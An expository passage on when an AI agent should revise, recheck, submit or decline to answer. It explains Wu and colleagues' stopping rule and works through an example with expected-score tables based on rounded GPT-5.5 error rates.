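Even an unimproved evaluator does less harm if the agent knows when to stop. Wu and colleagues give a rule for deciding between another revision and submitting the current answer. Let b be the chance that the answer is right, α the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and β the chance that it breaks a right one. Another revision helps only if b is below the level at which accuracy settles under repeated revision, which in this notation is

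α / (α + β).

The evaluator's error rates don't appear in the rule, but they determine how well the agent can estimate b. Wu and colleagues estimate α and β from up to 300 revisions with known results. These estimates become unreliable if the evaluator can barely distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the method falls back to replacing the current answer only when a new one scores better by a clear margin.

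In a stress test on GSM8K, an agent using the rule made an average of 0.72 revisions and was 60.6 percentage points more accurate than one that always revised five times. Always revising five times is a weak baseline, because in some of the paper's tests revisions made right answers wrong up to 94% of the time.

The rule leaves out the options of running another check or declining to answer. The following example adds both, using rounded rates for GPT-5.5 from Luo and colleagues' terminal tasks. Out of 1,000 first solutions, 500 are right. The agent's check passes 92% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, and the agent repairs 75% of the errors it detects. The other two rates are assumptions: revising breaks 10% of right solutions and fixes only 10% of wrong ones that passed the check.

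**If the check rejects the solution, the agent should revise.** The check rejects 290 solutions, of which 40 are right, so b, the chance that a rejected solution is right, is 14%. Revising helps when b is below 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.10), or 88%. Here it raises the chance of being right from 14% to 77%.

**If the check passes the solution, the agent should not revise without new evidence.** The check passes 710 solutions, of which 460 are right, so b is 65%. The limit is only 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.10), or 50%, because the agent has no reported error to work on.

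Whether to submit a solution that passed depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses C points, and no answer earns 0. Submitting raises the expected score only if b, the probability that a solution that passed is right, is greater than C / (1 + C). This threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses 1 point and 80% if it loses 4.

Suppose the agent can also run a different check based on other evidence. Among the 710 solutions, this check rejects 40 of the 460 right ones and 160 of the 250 wrong ones. The table gives the total score for each choice, before any deduction for checking and revising.

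| What the agent does with the 710 solutions | Right answers submitted | Wrong answers submitted | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submits all of them | 460 | 250 | 210 | −540 |
| Revises all of them, then submits | 439 | 271 | 168 | −645 |
| Runs the different check and submits only those that pass | 420 | 90 | 330 | 60 |
| Runs the different check, revises those it rejects, then submits all | 576 | 134 | 442 | 40 |
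| Submits none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When an error loses 1 point, the best choice is to run the different check and revise whatever it rejects. This gains 232 points over submitting at once, so it is worth doing if the deduction for the extra work is less than about a third of a point per solution. When an error loses 4 points, the agent should submit only the solutions that pass both checks. A revised solution has a 78% chance of being right, just short of the 80% needed to justify submitting it, so the agent would have to check it again first. The gain is only 60 points, so the check isn't worth running if the deduction for it is more than 0.08 points per solution.

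This works only if the different check catches errors that the agent's own check missed. If it only repeats the agent's own check, all 710 solutions pass again and b stays at 65%. The agent should then stop checking. If the penalty for an error is 1 point, it should submit the solution. If the penalty is 4 points, it should tell the user that it has a possible solution but can't verify it.
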